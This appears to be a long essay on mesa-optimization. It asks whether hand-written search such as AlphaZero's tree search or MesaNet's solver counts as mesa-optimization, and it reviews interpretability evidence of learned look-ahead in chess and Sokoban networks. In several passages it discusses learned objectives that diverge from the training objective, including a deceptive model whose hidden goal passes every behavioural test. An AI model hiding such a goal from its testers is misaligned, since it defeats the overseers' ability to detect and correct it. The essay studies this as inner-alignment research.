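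Flint and Vaniver had a similar dispute in the comments on *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, where they discussed AlphaZero as a combination of design and search. In Flint's sense of "search", which includes gradient descent, the hand-written tree search is the design part. Vaniver suggested that Go programs gain a great deal from some gradient descent, but that MuZero, which relies on it for more, is only somewhat better than AlphaZero.

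Another commenter found the distinction confusing. People designed PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. If AlphaZero is a hybrid because people wrote its tree search, OpenAI Five should be a hybrid because people wrote PPO, and that seemed wrong to the commenter. By the same reasoning, many proposals for building general AI with machine learning would be hybrids too. The commenter wondered whether the difference was that AlphaZero still uses its tree search after training, but disliked the implication that deleting the Monte Carlo tree search would leave a system that was "only search".

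Vaniver accepted that OpenAI Five is a hybrid and added that biological evolution is the only known thing that is search "all the way up". Vaniver still argued that it is useful to distinguish choices left to the network from choices made for it.

In mesa-optimization terms, PPO is OpenAI Five's base optimizer. It selects the weights but plays no part in choosing moves after training, whereas AlphaZero's tree search helps choose every move. The commenter's guess about what runs after training was therefore a good one, at least for this purpose. The odd consequence comes from the two meanings of "search". Deleting the hand-written tree search leaves a network that gradient descent produced, and calling that network entirely learned is not strange.

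Vaniver's reply is more helpful for hybrid systems because it applies the question to individual choices rather than whole systems, as the table above does. Vaniver also guessed that training any part of a system with gradient descent improves its performance on key metrics. MCTSnets fit this guess, but value iteration networks do not. When Tamar and colleagues gave each round its own weights, success on 16 × 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. Programmers can therefore have good reasons to exclude parts of a planner from training, and hybrids will not necessarily move toward fully learned search.

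### Hand-written message passing

A participant in an online discussion of AI world models asked whether a system would be a mesa-optimizer if training produced a Bayes net and programmers wrote the message passing used to query it. A Bayes net is a graph of variables with probabilities for how each depends on its neighbors. In message passing, neighboring variables repeatedly exchange numbers that summarize what the evidence implies. The participant noted that this is arguably an optimization algorithm. The only reply was that the Bayes net had been a way to picture a world model, not a prediction about how anyone would build one.

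One form of message passing looks for the most probable combination of values, which is a search for a high-scoring option. Strictly, this search does not count as mesa-optimization because programmers wrote it, as they did MuZero's tree search. The learned probabilities determine which options it searches through and how it scores them.

The questioner also asked whether a different optimizer could be encoded in the message passing. This question is harder, because a large enough net might represent the steps of some other procedure, such as comparing plans, and passing messages would then carry out those steps. That procedure would be learned, even though programmers wrote all the code that ran it. The same is true of any neural network. Programmers write the code that multiplies its weights by its inputs, but nobody thinks this makes everything the network computes hand-coded. Whether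 the exclusion applies to such a system depends on whether the procedure that does the optimizing was hand-written or learned.

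## The same search procedure, written by hand or learned

Suppose training finds a search procedure that matches a hand-written one step for step. Only the learned search would count as mesa-optimization, which is the strongest reason for calling the exclusion of hand-written search arbitrary.

Hubinger and colleagues come close to describing such a case when they imagine an ordinary DQN learning an algorithm like TreeQN's. Suppose a large network without a built-in tree learns to predict the same states as a trained TreeQN, give them the same values and combine those values in the same way. The two agents take the same action in every situation, and they make the same mistake when their values for an unfamiliar state are wrong. Only the network without the built-in tree is a mesa-optimizer, because it learned its search procedure in training.

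According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure". The two agents run the same algorithm, so either both are optimizers or neither is. Where the algorithm came from affects only whether an optimizer counts as a mesa-optimizer.

A term can define something by both its structure and its origin without contradiction. A burn from a stove is not sunburn, even if the damaged skin looks the same under a microscope. A doctor may treat both burns alike, but someone studying the effects of sunlight will count only the sunburn.

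Still, the origin of a search does not help predict what a fully understood system will do. Let S be everything the system computes, x its input, O its origin and Y its next action. Then

P(Y | S, x, O) = P(Y | S, x)

The charge of arbitrariness is right that anyone who worries only about how these two agents will act should worry about them equally. But this holds only if S includes the whole computation. A network that had learned TreeQN's tree might also have learned other things, and finding the tree would not rule them out.

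Further training could also change the learned tree procedure but not the built-in one. Research on small transformers provides a hand-written procedure and a learned one that don't differ even in this way.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest version of the task, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. The researchers drew a new matrix for every sequence, so the network could not memorize it and had to estimate it from the earlier vectors in that sequence.

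One way to estimate the matrix is to run gradient descent on the squared prediction error. In one dimension the matrix is a single number Φ, and the error is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ)²

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is twice the one before. At Φ = 0 the gradient is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. A step of size 0.1 moves Φ from 0 to 1, so the predicted next number is 1 × 4 = 4. A step of size 0.2 would move Φ to the correct value of 2, and the prediction would be 8.

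Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single layer of linear self-attention can carry out this step. Such a layer compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match. Here it multiplies the earlier numbers 1 and 2 by the current number 4, which gives weights of 4 and 8. It then applies these weights to the numbers that came next, 2 and 4, and adds the results to get 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40. Scaling by 0.1 gives 4, the same prediction as before.

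The proof gives the weights that do this, so a programmer could type them in. The researchers also trained a one-layer network on the prediction task, giving it each vector paired with the previous one, as the proof assumes. Training produced almost exactly the same solution, with a learned step size and starting value for Φ.

Suppose one programmer types in a layer's weights and another trains a layer that ends up with the same weights. The two files are identical, run on the same code and would change in the same way under further training, so nobody could tell from the files which one holds the mesa-optimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues accept this consequence, since they use the term "to emphasize that it is acquired through training".

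Their evidence is weaker for larger networks. In deeper networks made only of linear attention, a formula with 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy, but the researchers found the formula hard to interpret as optimization. In standard seven-layer transformers, prediction error fell with longer sequences much as it would under seven steps of an optimizer the researchers had designed. They could also use the network's activity to decode quantities that such an optimizer would compute. Another algorithm might produce similar results, and all the tasks were synthetic.

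### Does a gradient step count as an optimizer?

Participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether transformers like these fit the 2019 definition. One argued that they do, because they run gradient descent on a particular objective, the squared error. Another replied that the definition requires an objective represented inside the system, and that these transformers have none. In the second participant's view, they compute one fixed function that happens to be the derivative of something, unlike a program that can take the derivative of any function it receives.

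The attention layer in the example fits that description. It computes weighted sums and stores neither L nor a procedure for differentiating it. Minimizing the absolute error instead would require a different layer. The second participant added that without such a requirement, one could call any program an optimizer by choosing a function that its actual behavior maximizes. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about bottle caps, which trivially "optimize" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

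The first participant thought it sensible to require that a search can be redirected to another objective, but asked how easy redirecting it must be. There may be no clear cutoff between, for example, a network that a prompt can switch between three kinds of error and one that someone can redirect only by changing a parameter inside it.

A third participant thought the label mattered little, because an optimizer becomes dangerous when it evaluates real-world consequences, and these models only fit data. A fourth agreed that the models do not evaluate consequences but thought the result still countered the claim that networks are unlikely to learn any internal optimization algorithm.

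The objection about redirecting applies equally to the layer with typed-in weights, so it gives no reason to treat the two files differently. It is a good objection, at least for a single gradient step, which does not obviously search through anything. But the participants were arguing about whether the structure is an optimizer, and the exclusion of hand-coded search matters only if it is.

### A designed part called a mesa-layer

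Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a *mesa-layer* that solves the estimation problem. It computes the Φ that minimizes the squared error plus a small penalty on large values, whereas the attention layer takes only one step of gradient descent. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the mesa-layer would return a number just under 2. They reasoned that if ordinary transformers gradually learn to approximate this solution, building it in should help. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer did predict better than any other model they tested, including seven-layer transformers.

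The name "mesa-layer" is confusing because the same paper reserves "mesa-optimizer" for what training produces, but people wrote the mesa-layer's optimization procedure. Training determines only which data enter the estimation problem and how strong the penalty is. By the 2019 definition, neither a mesa-layer nor TreeQN's built-in tree makes a network a mesa-optimizer.

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) made the layer practical for language models of up to a billion parameters. They used the conjugate gradient method, a standard algorithm that approaches the solution step by step. With 30 steps per problem, the largest model predicted text about as well as a comparable transformer on average, but it was worse at recalling facts from earlier in a passage (41.8% against 52.3%). When the solver could stop as soon as its error was small enough, the model performed equally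 well with only about nine steps on average.

*MesaNet* says that training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". Shah expected the term "mesa-optimization" to cover this combination of a learned objective and a hand-written optimizer. MesaNet's solver is also more clearly an optimizer than the trained attention layer, because it keeps improving an answer until it meets a stopping rule.

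### Planning outside and inside a language model

Programmers can write a search program that calls a language model, or train the model to write the search out itself. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues did both with one transformer of 2.7 billion parameters, trained only on text records of board games. Given a chess position, the model lists legal moves and estimates the chance of winning with each, which it learned to do from Stockfish's evaluations. It can also write down the position that follows from a move.

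In *external* planning, a hand-written MCTS much like AlphaZero's uses the model to supply values, legal moves and resulting positions, and derives its priors from the values. The hand-written program selects which branch to explore next. If the model's output breaks the required format, the program gives that position a value of minus infinity so the search avoids it.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
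|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

On the Elo rating scale, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Schultz and colleagues caution that these figures are inexact, because they anchored the scale to ratings from fast games that their search is too slow to play.

For *internal* planning, they wrote out search trees as text and trained the model further on data that included them. The prompt sets how many moves ahead to look and how many moves to consider in each position. The model then writes the tree, carries the values back to the starting position and picks a move, without an external program guiding it. In one example, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After searching one move past each of its top three choices, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

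The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and its Elo rose as the trees grew. The games ended once one side led by the equivalent of 12 pawns, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in winning positions. Internal and external planning also used different procedures. The internal version imitated minimax, which assumes that each player chooses their own best move, and it searched at most two moves deep in the tests. The experiment therefore does not show whether a search works better inside or outside the model.

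The external search clearly does not count as mesa-optimization, because programmers coded it. The internal search runs on trained weights, which suggests that the model is a mesa-optimizer. But programmers chose this procedure too, and taught it to the model through examples. They also trained the model specifically to search, which is closer to meta-optimization, although one could reply that its real task was to play chess. The case is borderline because people can specify a search without writing the code that runs it.

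Programmers also know less about the learned search than about the hand-written one. Apart from bugs, hand-written code always builds the specified tree, while the trained model usually does. Even when the tree in the text is correct, the model may not have used it to choose the move, since the network also does computation that doesn't appear in the text. Elo rises with larger trees, which suggests that the model uses them but doesn't show that it did so for any particular move.

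### Search in the text of reasoning models

Schultz and colleagues showed their model how to search. Developers of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can instead let training determine the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both this approach and a hand-written tree search.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program rewards those that are correct and in the required format. Training then compares each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

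A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, A is about 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The formula has no term that rewards a model for checking its work or trying another approach, but R1-Zero increasingly did both during training. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

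R1-Zero might have picked up these habits from texts that other reasoning models had written. To test whether reinforcement learning works without such texts, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while the standard instruction-following version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 7.9%. But human writing also contains many failed attempts and corrections, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a pattern the model already had.

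When DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), it prompted a model to divide its answers into steps. The search, guided by a separate value model, looked for good sequences of steps, and DeepSeek trained both models on the answers the search found. This was hard to scale up because text can continue in far more ways than a chess game. When DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each step, the search could get stuck on mediocre answers. It was also hard to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning. DeepSeek found that MCTS can still help a trained model answer questions, and did not conclude that the training method could never work.

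Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, gave a related explanation in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang* (2026). AlphaZero's selection rule relies on visit counts, which are informative in Go because the search returns to promising moves many times. A language model almost never produces the same line of reasoning twice, so visit counts would provide little information. Patel asked whether language models already learn to do MCTS themselves when they abandon one approach and try another. Jang answered that they do something that looks like human reasoning without an explicit tree, and he thought forward search might return.

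Tree search has since worked during training, so DeepSeek's difficulties do not show that hand-written search fails for language models in general. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that adding tree search to reinforcement learning gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters an average of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for that size at the time, and used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours.

Under the exclusion, an outer tree search does not make a reasoning system a mesa-optimizer. The exploration that R1-Zero learned could make it one, because DeepSeek did not write that procedure, even though it wanted to encourage what it calls "in-context search abilities". It is less clear whether this exploration meets the definition of an optimizer, because a model may drop an approach when the algebra fails, without scoring it against the alternatives. The text does not show whether R1-Zero made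 such a comparison.

The exploration was also uneven. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on a task of discovering new combinations of elements. R1 explored more strategically than ordinary language models and came close to human performance, but it retried failed combinations more often than people or OpenAI's o1 did. A programmer could prevent such repeats in a hand-written search by keeping a list of past failures, whereas researchers have to test a trained model to discover them.

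Developers can combine hand-written search with learned search. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with single answers and 86.7% when a program took the most common of many answers. The same kind of vote raised the score of GPT-4o, which does not write long chains of thought, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The hand-written vote adds to R1's learned exploration but cannot replace it.

### When origin stops being informative

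These examples suggest a reply to the charge that the distinction is arbitrary. Knowing whether a search was written by hand or learned gives an investigator evidence about whatever they do not yet know about the system. It adds nothing once they know the whole computation, but investigators rarely start with that knowledge.

Suppose two maze planners, one with a hand-written objective and one with a learned objective, have been trained or tested only in mazes with red doors. We might be 99% confident that the first seeks doors, allowing for a bug, but only 50% confident that the second does, because it might seek red things instead. Running them in more mazes with red doors would not change either figure.

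Suppose we put each planner in a maze with a blue door and a red object, and a planner reaches the thing it seeks 95% of the time and the other thing 5% of the time. If both planners go to the door, our confidence that each seeks the door rises to 95% for the learned planner and 99.95% for the hand-written one. After a second such result, it is 99.7% for the learned planner, and whether a planner was learned or written by hand hardly matters for this question.

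Those tests distinguish only between two objectives we had already thought of. The learned planner might have a third objective that agrees with "reach a door" in every test we run, and a deceptive model would be an extreme case of this. Knowing whether a planner was learned or written by hand may therefore remain informative long after behavioral tests have stopped revealing differences. We would no longer need that information if we could explain how the system works on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

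Researchers nearly have such an account for the one-layer transformer, because they can compare its weights with those in the proof. They know less about Schultz and colleagues' internal planner: they know which procedure its training examples followed and how often its trees had the right shape, but not everything the network does while writing them. They can read R1's exploration but can't tell from it what makes the model abandon one line of reasoning for another. Because training produced this behavior, researchers still have a reason to look for objectives and habits that nobody planned.

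Knowing whether a search procedure was written by hand or learned can remain useful even when researchers fully understand one system, because developers usually train more than one. Another copy of MesaNet will have the same conjugate gradient solver, since programmers put it there. But if an ordinary transformer learned its algorithm, a new training run could produce a different one, so researchers need to check whether their findings still apply.

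## Whether AlphaZero's network also searches

AlphaZero's tree search is not mesa-optimization because it is hand-coded, but that doesn't settle whether its network is a mesa-optimizer. Gradient descent selected the network's weights, which could in principle carry out their own search while turning a position into move probabilities. AlphaZero's hand-coded optimizer would then contain a mesa-optimizer and call it hundreds of times per move.

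Hubinger and colleagues expect hand-coded search to make learned search less useful, because it leaves less for the network to do. But AlphaZero's training seems to encourage learned search. The policy head learns to predict the share of visits the tree search gives each move, and one way to predict what a search will find is to look ahead. Looking ahead might also help the value head, which predicts the results of games in which both sides searched before every move.

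### Whether a built-in search removes the incentive

The 2019 paper's toy model, described earlier, offers a way to check the first expectation. P is the number of bits of optimization available to training, N is the number of different task instances, x is the number of bits that a learned search applies to each instance, and f(x) is what training must spend to find that search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the base optimizer selects the x that gives each instance the most optimization:

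x\* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

f(x) cannot exceed P. Suppose that P = 100, N = 10 and f(x) = x². Without any learned search, each instance receives 100/10 = 10 bits. Raising x increases the second term and reduces the first, and the two effects balance when 1 − x/5 = 0, so x\* = 5. Training then uses 25 bits to find the search and divides the other 75 among the 10 instances, so each instance receives a total of 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 bits. In a less varied environment with N = 2, x\* would be 1. With N = 20, it would be 10, which uses all of P.

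As our own extension of the model, suppose that a hand-coded search supplies h bits to every instance at no cost to training. Each instance then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x + h

Since h does not depend on x, it raises the total by the same amount for every x. The best x is still 5, and the total there becomes 12.5 + h. In this version of the model, adding a hand-coded search does not weaken the incentive to learn another one.

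The incentive disappears only if more optimization stops improving performance. Suppose 12.5 bits are enough to solve the task and further bits don't help. Without hand-coded search, only a network with x = 5 reaches 12.5 bits. With hand-coded search at h = 2.5, a network with x = 0 does too, because 10 + 0 + 2.5 = 12.5. A learned search would then bring no improvement, and a bias toward fast computation would favor networks without one.

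Extra optimization can also stop helping because the two searches duplicate each other. If only the stronger search counts, a network with x = 5 still gives a total of 12.5 when h is small. A network that doesn't search gives 10 + h, which is better once h is above 2.5.

Chess and Go do not seem to have reached such a ceiling. The hand-written search that Schultz and colleagues built around a language model was still getting stronger at 2,000 simulations per move. It is harder to say how much a learned search would duplicate the tree search, since both would examine continuations of the same game.

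Another crude assumption in the model is that f(x) hardly depends on N, because optimization is a general method that works much the same everywhere. A reader commenting on the forum version by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues objected that efficient searches exploit the structure of their problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the network has no loops and hard in general. One of the authors agreed that f(x) would vary somewhat with the environment.

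The model has a more basic problem when applied to AlphaZero. It assumes that training rewards the combined effect of everything that optimizes, but AlphaZero's loss compares only the network's own outputs with their targets. The h bits from the tree search improve those targets, which gives the network more to match and never lowers the loss. The first expectation suits TreeQN better, because TreeQN's training scores the output of the whole tree, so a good built-in search can make up for a network that doesn't search.

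A hand-coded search might still make a learned one less likely by affecting how programmers design the network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, note that the leading chess engines use value networks tuned for speed because the search has to evaluate many positions. A fast network has less computation available for a search of its own. In the toy model, this puts a cap on x. If one pass through the network can supply at most 3 bits, the best choice is x = 3, and the total is 9.1 + 3 = 12.1.

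### Learning from the results of a search

In the earlier two-move example, the policy head gave move A the higher probability, but the search gave 4 of its 7 visits to B. To match that result, the network has to give B the higher probability before any search begins. It might do this by detecting a feature of the position that usually makes moves like B good, or by computing within its layers what is likely to happen after each move.

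Training does not favor either method directly. The language model trained on written-out search trees had the search steps in its training data, whereas AlphaZero's policy head is trained only on the final visit shares, so training rewards any computation that predicts those shares well. The network could not copy the tree search step by step, because each of the 800 simulations depends on the ones before it, and the network must produce its output in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If it searches, its search must be much shorter than the original or do many steps in parallel.

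The reader who objected to the toy model's assumption about f(x) also doubted that an ordinary network would need something like a tree search to play chess well. The reader expected that a large enough set of learned heuristics would be enough. An author replied that it was unclear how much search AlphaZero's policy network does, but suspected that it does some and that it would need to do more to match the full program.

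Another commenter invented a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, and after every turn a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, replaces the string with an unpredictable-looking one. The first bit of the string after ten turns decides the winner. Good and bad strings have no visible pattern, so a player can do little except try the 1,024 possible continuations. The reader accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but couldn't define which tasks those were. Chess is much less extreme because players can learn a lot about most positions from patterns, but some combinations of moves look bad until a player calculates them.

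### How well the networks play alone

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search by always playing the move with the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds per move, reached 5,185. A gap of more than 2,000 points means the network alone would almost never beat the full program. But the network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 and used a tree search running on 176 graphics processors.

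Ruoss and colleagues held a chess tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. They also tested each player on 10,000 puzzles that each required a whole sequence of correct moves.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Lc0, policy head alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
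| Lc0, value head alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Lc0, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |

Ruoss and colleagues trained the transformer in the last row themselves. They used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The transformer learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. Like AlphaZero's policy head, it therefore learned from the results of a search it did not perform.

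In fast games on the website Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It had help from a hand-written loop, which used it to rate every legal move and then played the highest-rated one. When its five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

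Memorization can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the transformer's training data. The number of layers mattered. Among smaller transformers with equal parameter counts, those with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of a smaller puzzle set, and one with 8 layers solved 79.5%. Performance leveled off at about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a deep network may be able to carry out the repeated steps of a search in successive layers. But extra layers also help networks recognize complicated patterns, so the result only hints at search.

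The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Lc0 in April 2026, though on a different scale from Lichess's. Researchers can't tell from a network's playing strength whether its moves come from an internal search or from very good heuristics, so they have to examine its internals.

Evidence from inside the network could support claims of different strength. The weakest is that the network represents future moves without comparing them with alternatives. A stronger claim is that it compares alternative lines of play. The strongest is that it chooses among those lines according to an objective it represents internally, and only this would make it a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition.

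### Future moves in Lc0's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) with its tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its developers trained it on the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it is well suited to studying the effects of imitating a search.

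The transformer keeps a separate set of internal activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead to the checkmate, the activations for h4 should affect its choice, even though the next move is to g6.

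To test this, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, for example with one piece removed. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered version. If the network's preference for the correct move drops sharply, the replaced activations held information the network was using.

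The third move is the player's own next move, after the opponent's reply, and the square where it lands was unusually important. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

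They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, and setting just this one to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the third move from the network's activations. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

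The probe shows that the network contains the information, and the other two experiments show that the network uses it. Together they are good evidence that Lc0's network represents future moves, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar but weaker evidence for the fifth and seventh moves.

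The squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect in either study, which is odd for a search, because a chess program that searches has to consider what the opponent might do. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, and Cruz's probes could read some information about the replies. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, a process they say one might call search.

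### Comparing lines of play

Cruz made a first attempt at that test, using 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. The network gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Cruz then patched the square of the third move in one line. This often raised the probability of the first move in the other line, as one would expect if the network were comparing the two lines.

However, the network's probabilities add up to one, so anything that weakens one move raises the probabilities of the rest. Each line might separately add support to its own first move, and the two might affect each other only when the network turns its scores into probabilities. Cruz found that the attention head from the earlier study handled the two lines independently, which fits this explanation. Adding up support for each move and favoring the highest total is a very simple kind of comparison. Cruz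 also concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The evidence from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is stronger. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no search code, no built-in model of the game and no search to imitate. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play. Its network has three layers, which run three times before every move and keep a memory from one move to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that this kind of memory would favor mesa-optimizers, because it gives a network more time to finish a computation.

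Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

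Bush and colleagues then watched these routes develop. In one example, the agent started with an obvious route for a box, dropped it because it was infeasible, and built a longer one. In others, it extended a route forward from a box or backward from a target, or worked on several routes at once. The researchers could also steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by altering the activations that encoded the original. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

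Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. The network stores planned moves in specific channels, called path channels. The weights connecting these channels encode how each action changes a position and extend a plan step by step from both ends. At an obstacle, the network produces negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace them. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

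Besides representing future moves, these agents build routes, reject some and replace them with others. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a search that runs forward and backward in parallel. So gradient descent can produce search-like planning without any search to imitate. Whether imitating a search makes such planning more likely is still unknown, since testing that would require comparing two similar networks, one trained on the results of a search and one not.

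### Search under an explicit objective

The 2019 definition requires more than rejecting routes that don't work. The negative values in the Sokoban network resemble a score, but they mark steps as blocked and don't clearly rank two routes that would both work. Arguably, the objective lies in the planning backward from the targets, since a route is complete when it connects a box to a target. The Sokoban agents are close to mesa-optimizers, and they qualify if "explicitly represented" is read generously.

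Lc0's network is further from meeting the definition. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed activations from the network's intermediate layers to the policy head to see which move it would have chosen at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not.

The look-ahead still worked in these positions. The tests from Jenner and colleagues' study gave much the same results as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. But 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers favored safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

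Sandmann and colleagues ran Lc0's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target did not cause the network's errors. The value head also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's choice in 97.0% of cases. The policy network had evidently learned some look-ahead from imitating searches, but also a preference for safe moves that could override it.

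This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network picks whichever line scores highest on a single objective. Its look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the move. The network's real objective could include safety, which would make the sacrifices score badly. Supporting that explanation would require evidence that the network rates whole lines for safety and chooses between them on that basis, but Sandmann and colleagues measured only its preferences among immediate moves.

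The evidence about AlphaZero's own network is indirect. The network is convolutional, with 27.6 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the Lc0 network, and its policy head plays much weaker chess than Lc0's. Jenner and colleagues point out that earlier studies of AlphaZero's internals did not specifically look for search or look-ahead. AlphaZero's policy head, like Lc0's, learned to match search results, so I expect it to represent some future moves. But I see no good reason yet to call the network a mesa-optimizer.

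If AlphaZero's network is a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective might not match its base objective. Training rewards the policy head for predicting what share of the tree search's visits each move receives, while an internal search might look for moves that win. The two objectives would usually favor the same moves, but they could favor different ones in positions where the tree search tends to go wrong.

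The tree search would also limit the effect of a bad internal search in the policy head, because it uses the policy head's probabilities only to choose which moves to explore first. With enough simulations, for example, the full Lc0 engine solved the forgotten puzzles, whose correct moves its policy network had passed over. It needed fewer simulations when Sandmann and colleagues took the probabilities from the second-to-last layer instead.

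## Definitions that do not ask where the search came from

Under the 2019 definition, AlphaZero's network might be a mesa-optimizer, but its hand-written tree search cannot make it one. Other researchers have proposed concepts that don't depend on who wrote the search, and some that don't require search at all. These concepts lead to different conclusions about AlphaZero.

### Hand-written planners steered by rewards

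Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the human brain, argued in 2020 that a system can have an inner alignment problem even if people wrote its planning algorithm. He called such a system a *steered optimizer*. Its inner layer is a hand-coded algorithm that learns about the world, forms goals and makes plans. An outer layer monitors the inner one as it runs and sends it signals, such as rewards, to steer its goals.

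Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly this way. When someone tries a new food and loves it, the subcortex sends a signal to the neocortex, which gains a new goal and may make elaborate plans to get that food again. Steering can also fail, as when a person refuses to try a drug for fear of addiction and so protects their current goals from a signal that would change them.

Byrnes compared steered optimizers with mesa-optimizers on six points. The last column below answers the same questions for AlphaZero.

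| | Mesa-optimizer | Steered optimizer | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer layer | Scores the inner algorithm and changes it by gradient descent | Watches the inner algorithm and sends it signals | Gradient descent changes the network but not the search |
| Inner layer | Any algorithm that training finds | A known algorithm that learns, plans and acts | A known search that calls a trained network |
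| Legibility without special tools | Always opaque | Clear at first, then less and less so | Clear search, opaque network |
| Inner objective | Possibly none, otherwise unknown | Formed from the signals, unknown at any given time | A coded final score and learned estimates of it |
| Training episodes | Probably millions | As few as one | 44 million games for chess |
| In use in 2020? | Not really | None that Byrnes knew of | Yes |

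The main difference, shown in the first two rows, is that gradient descent can rewrite a mesa-optimizer's planning procedure, while steering only affects what a fixed procedure learns. This makes a steered optimizer easy to understand at first, but Byrnes compares its later state to an adult brain, which is full of ideas that a newborn's brain lacks.

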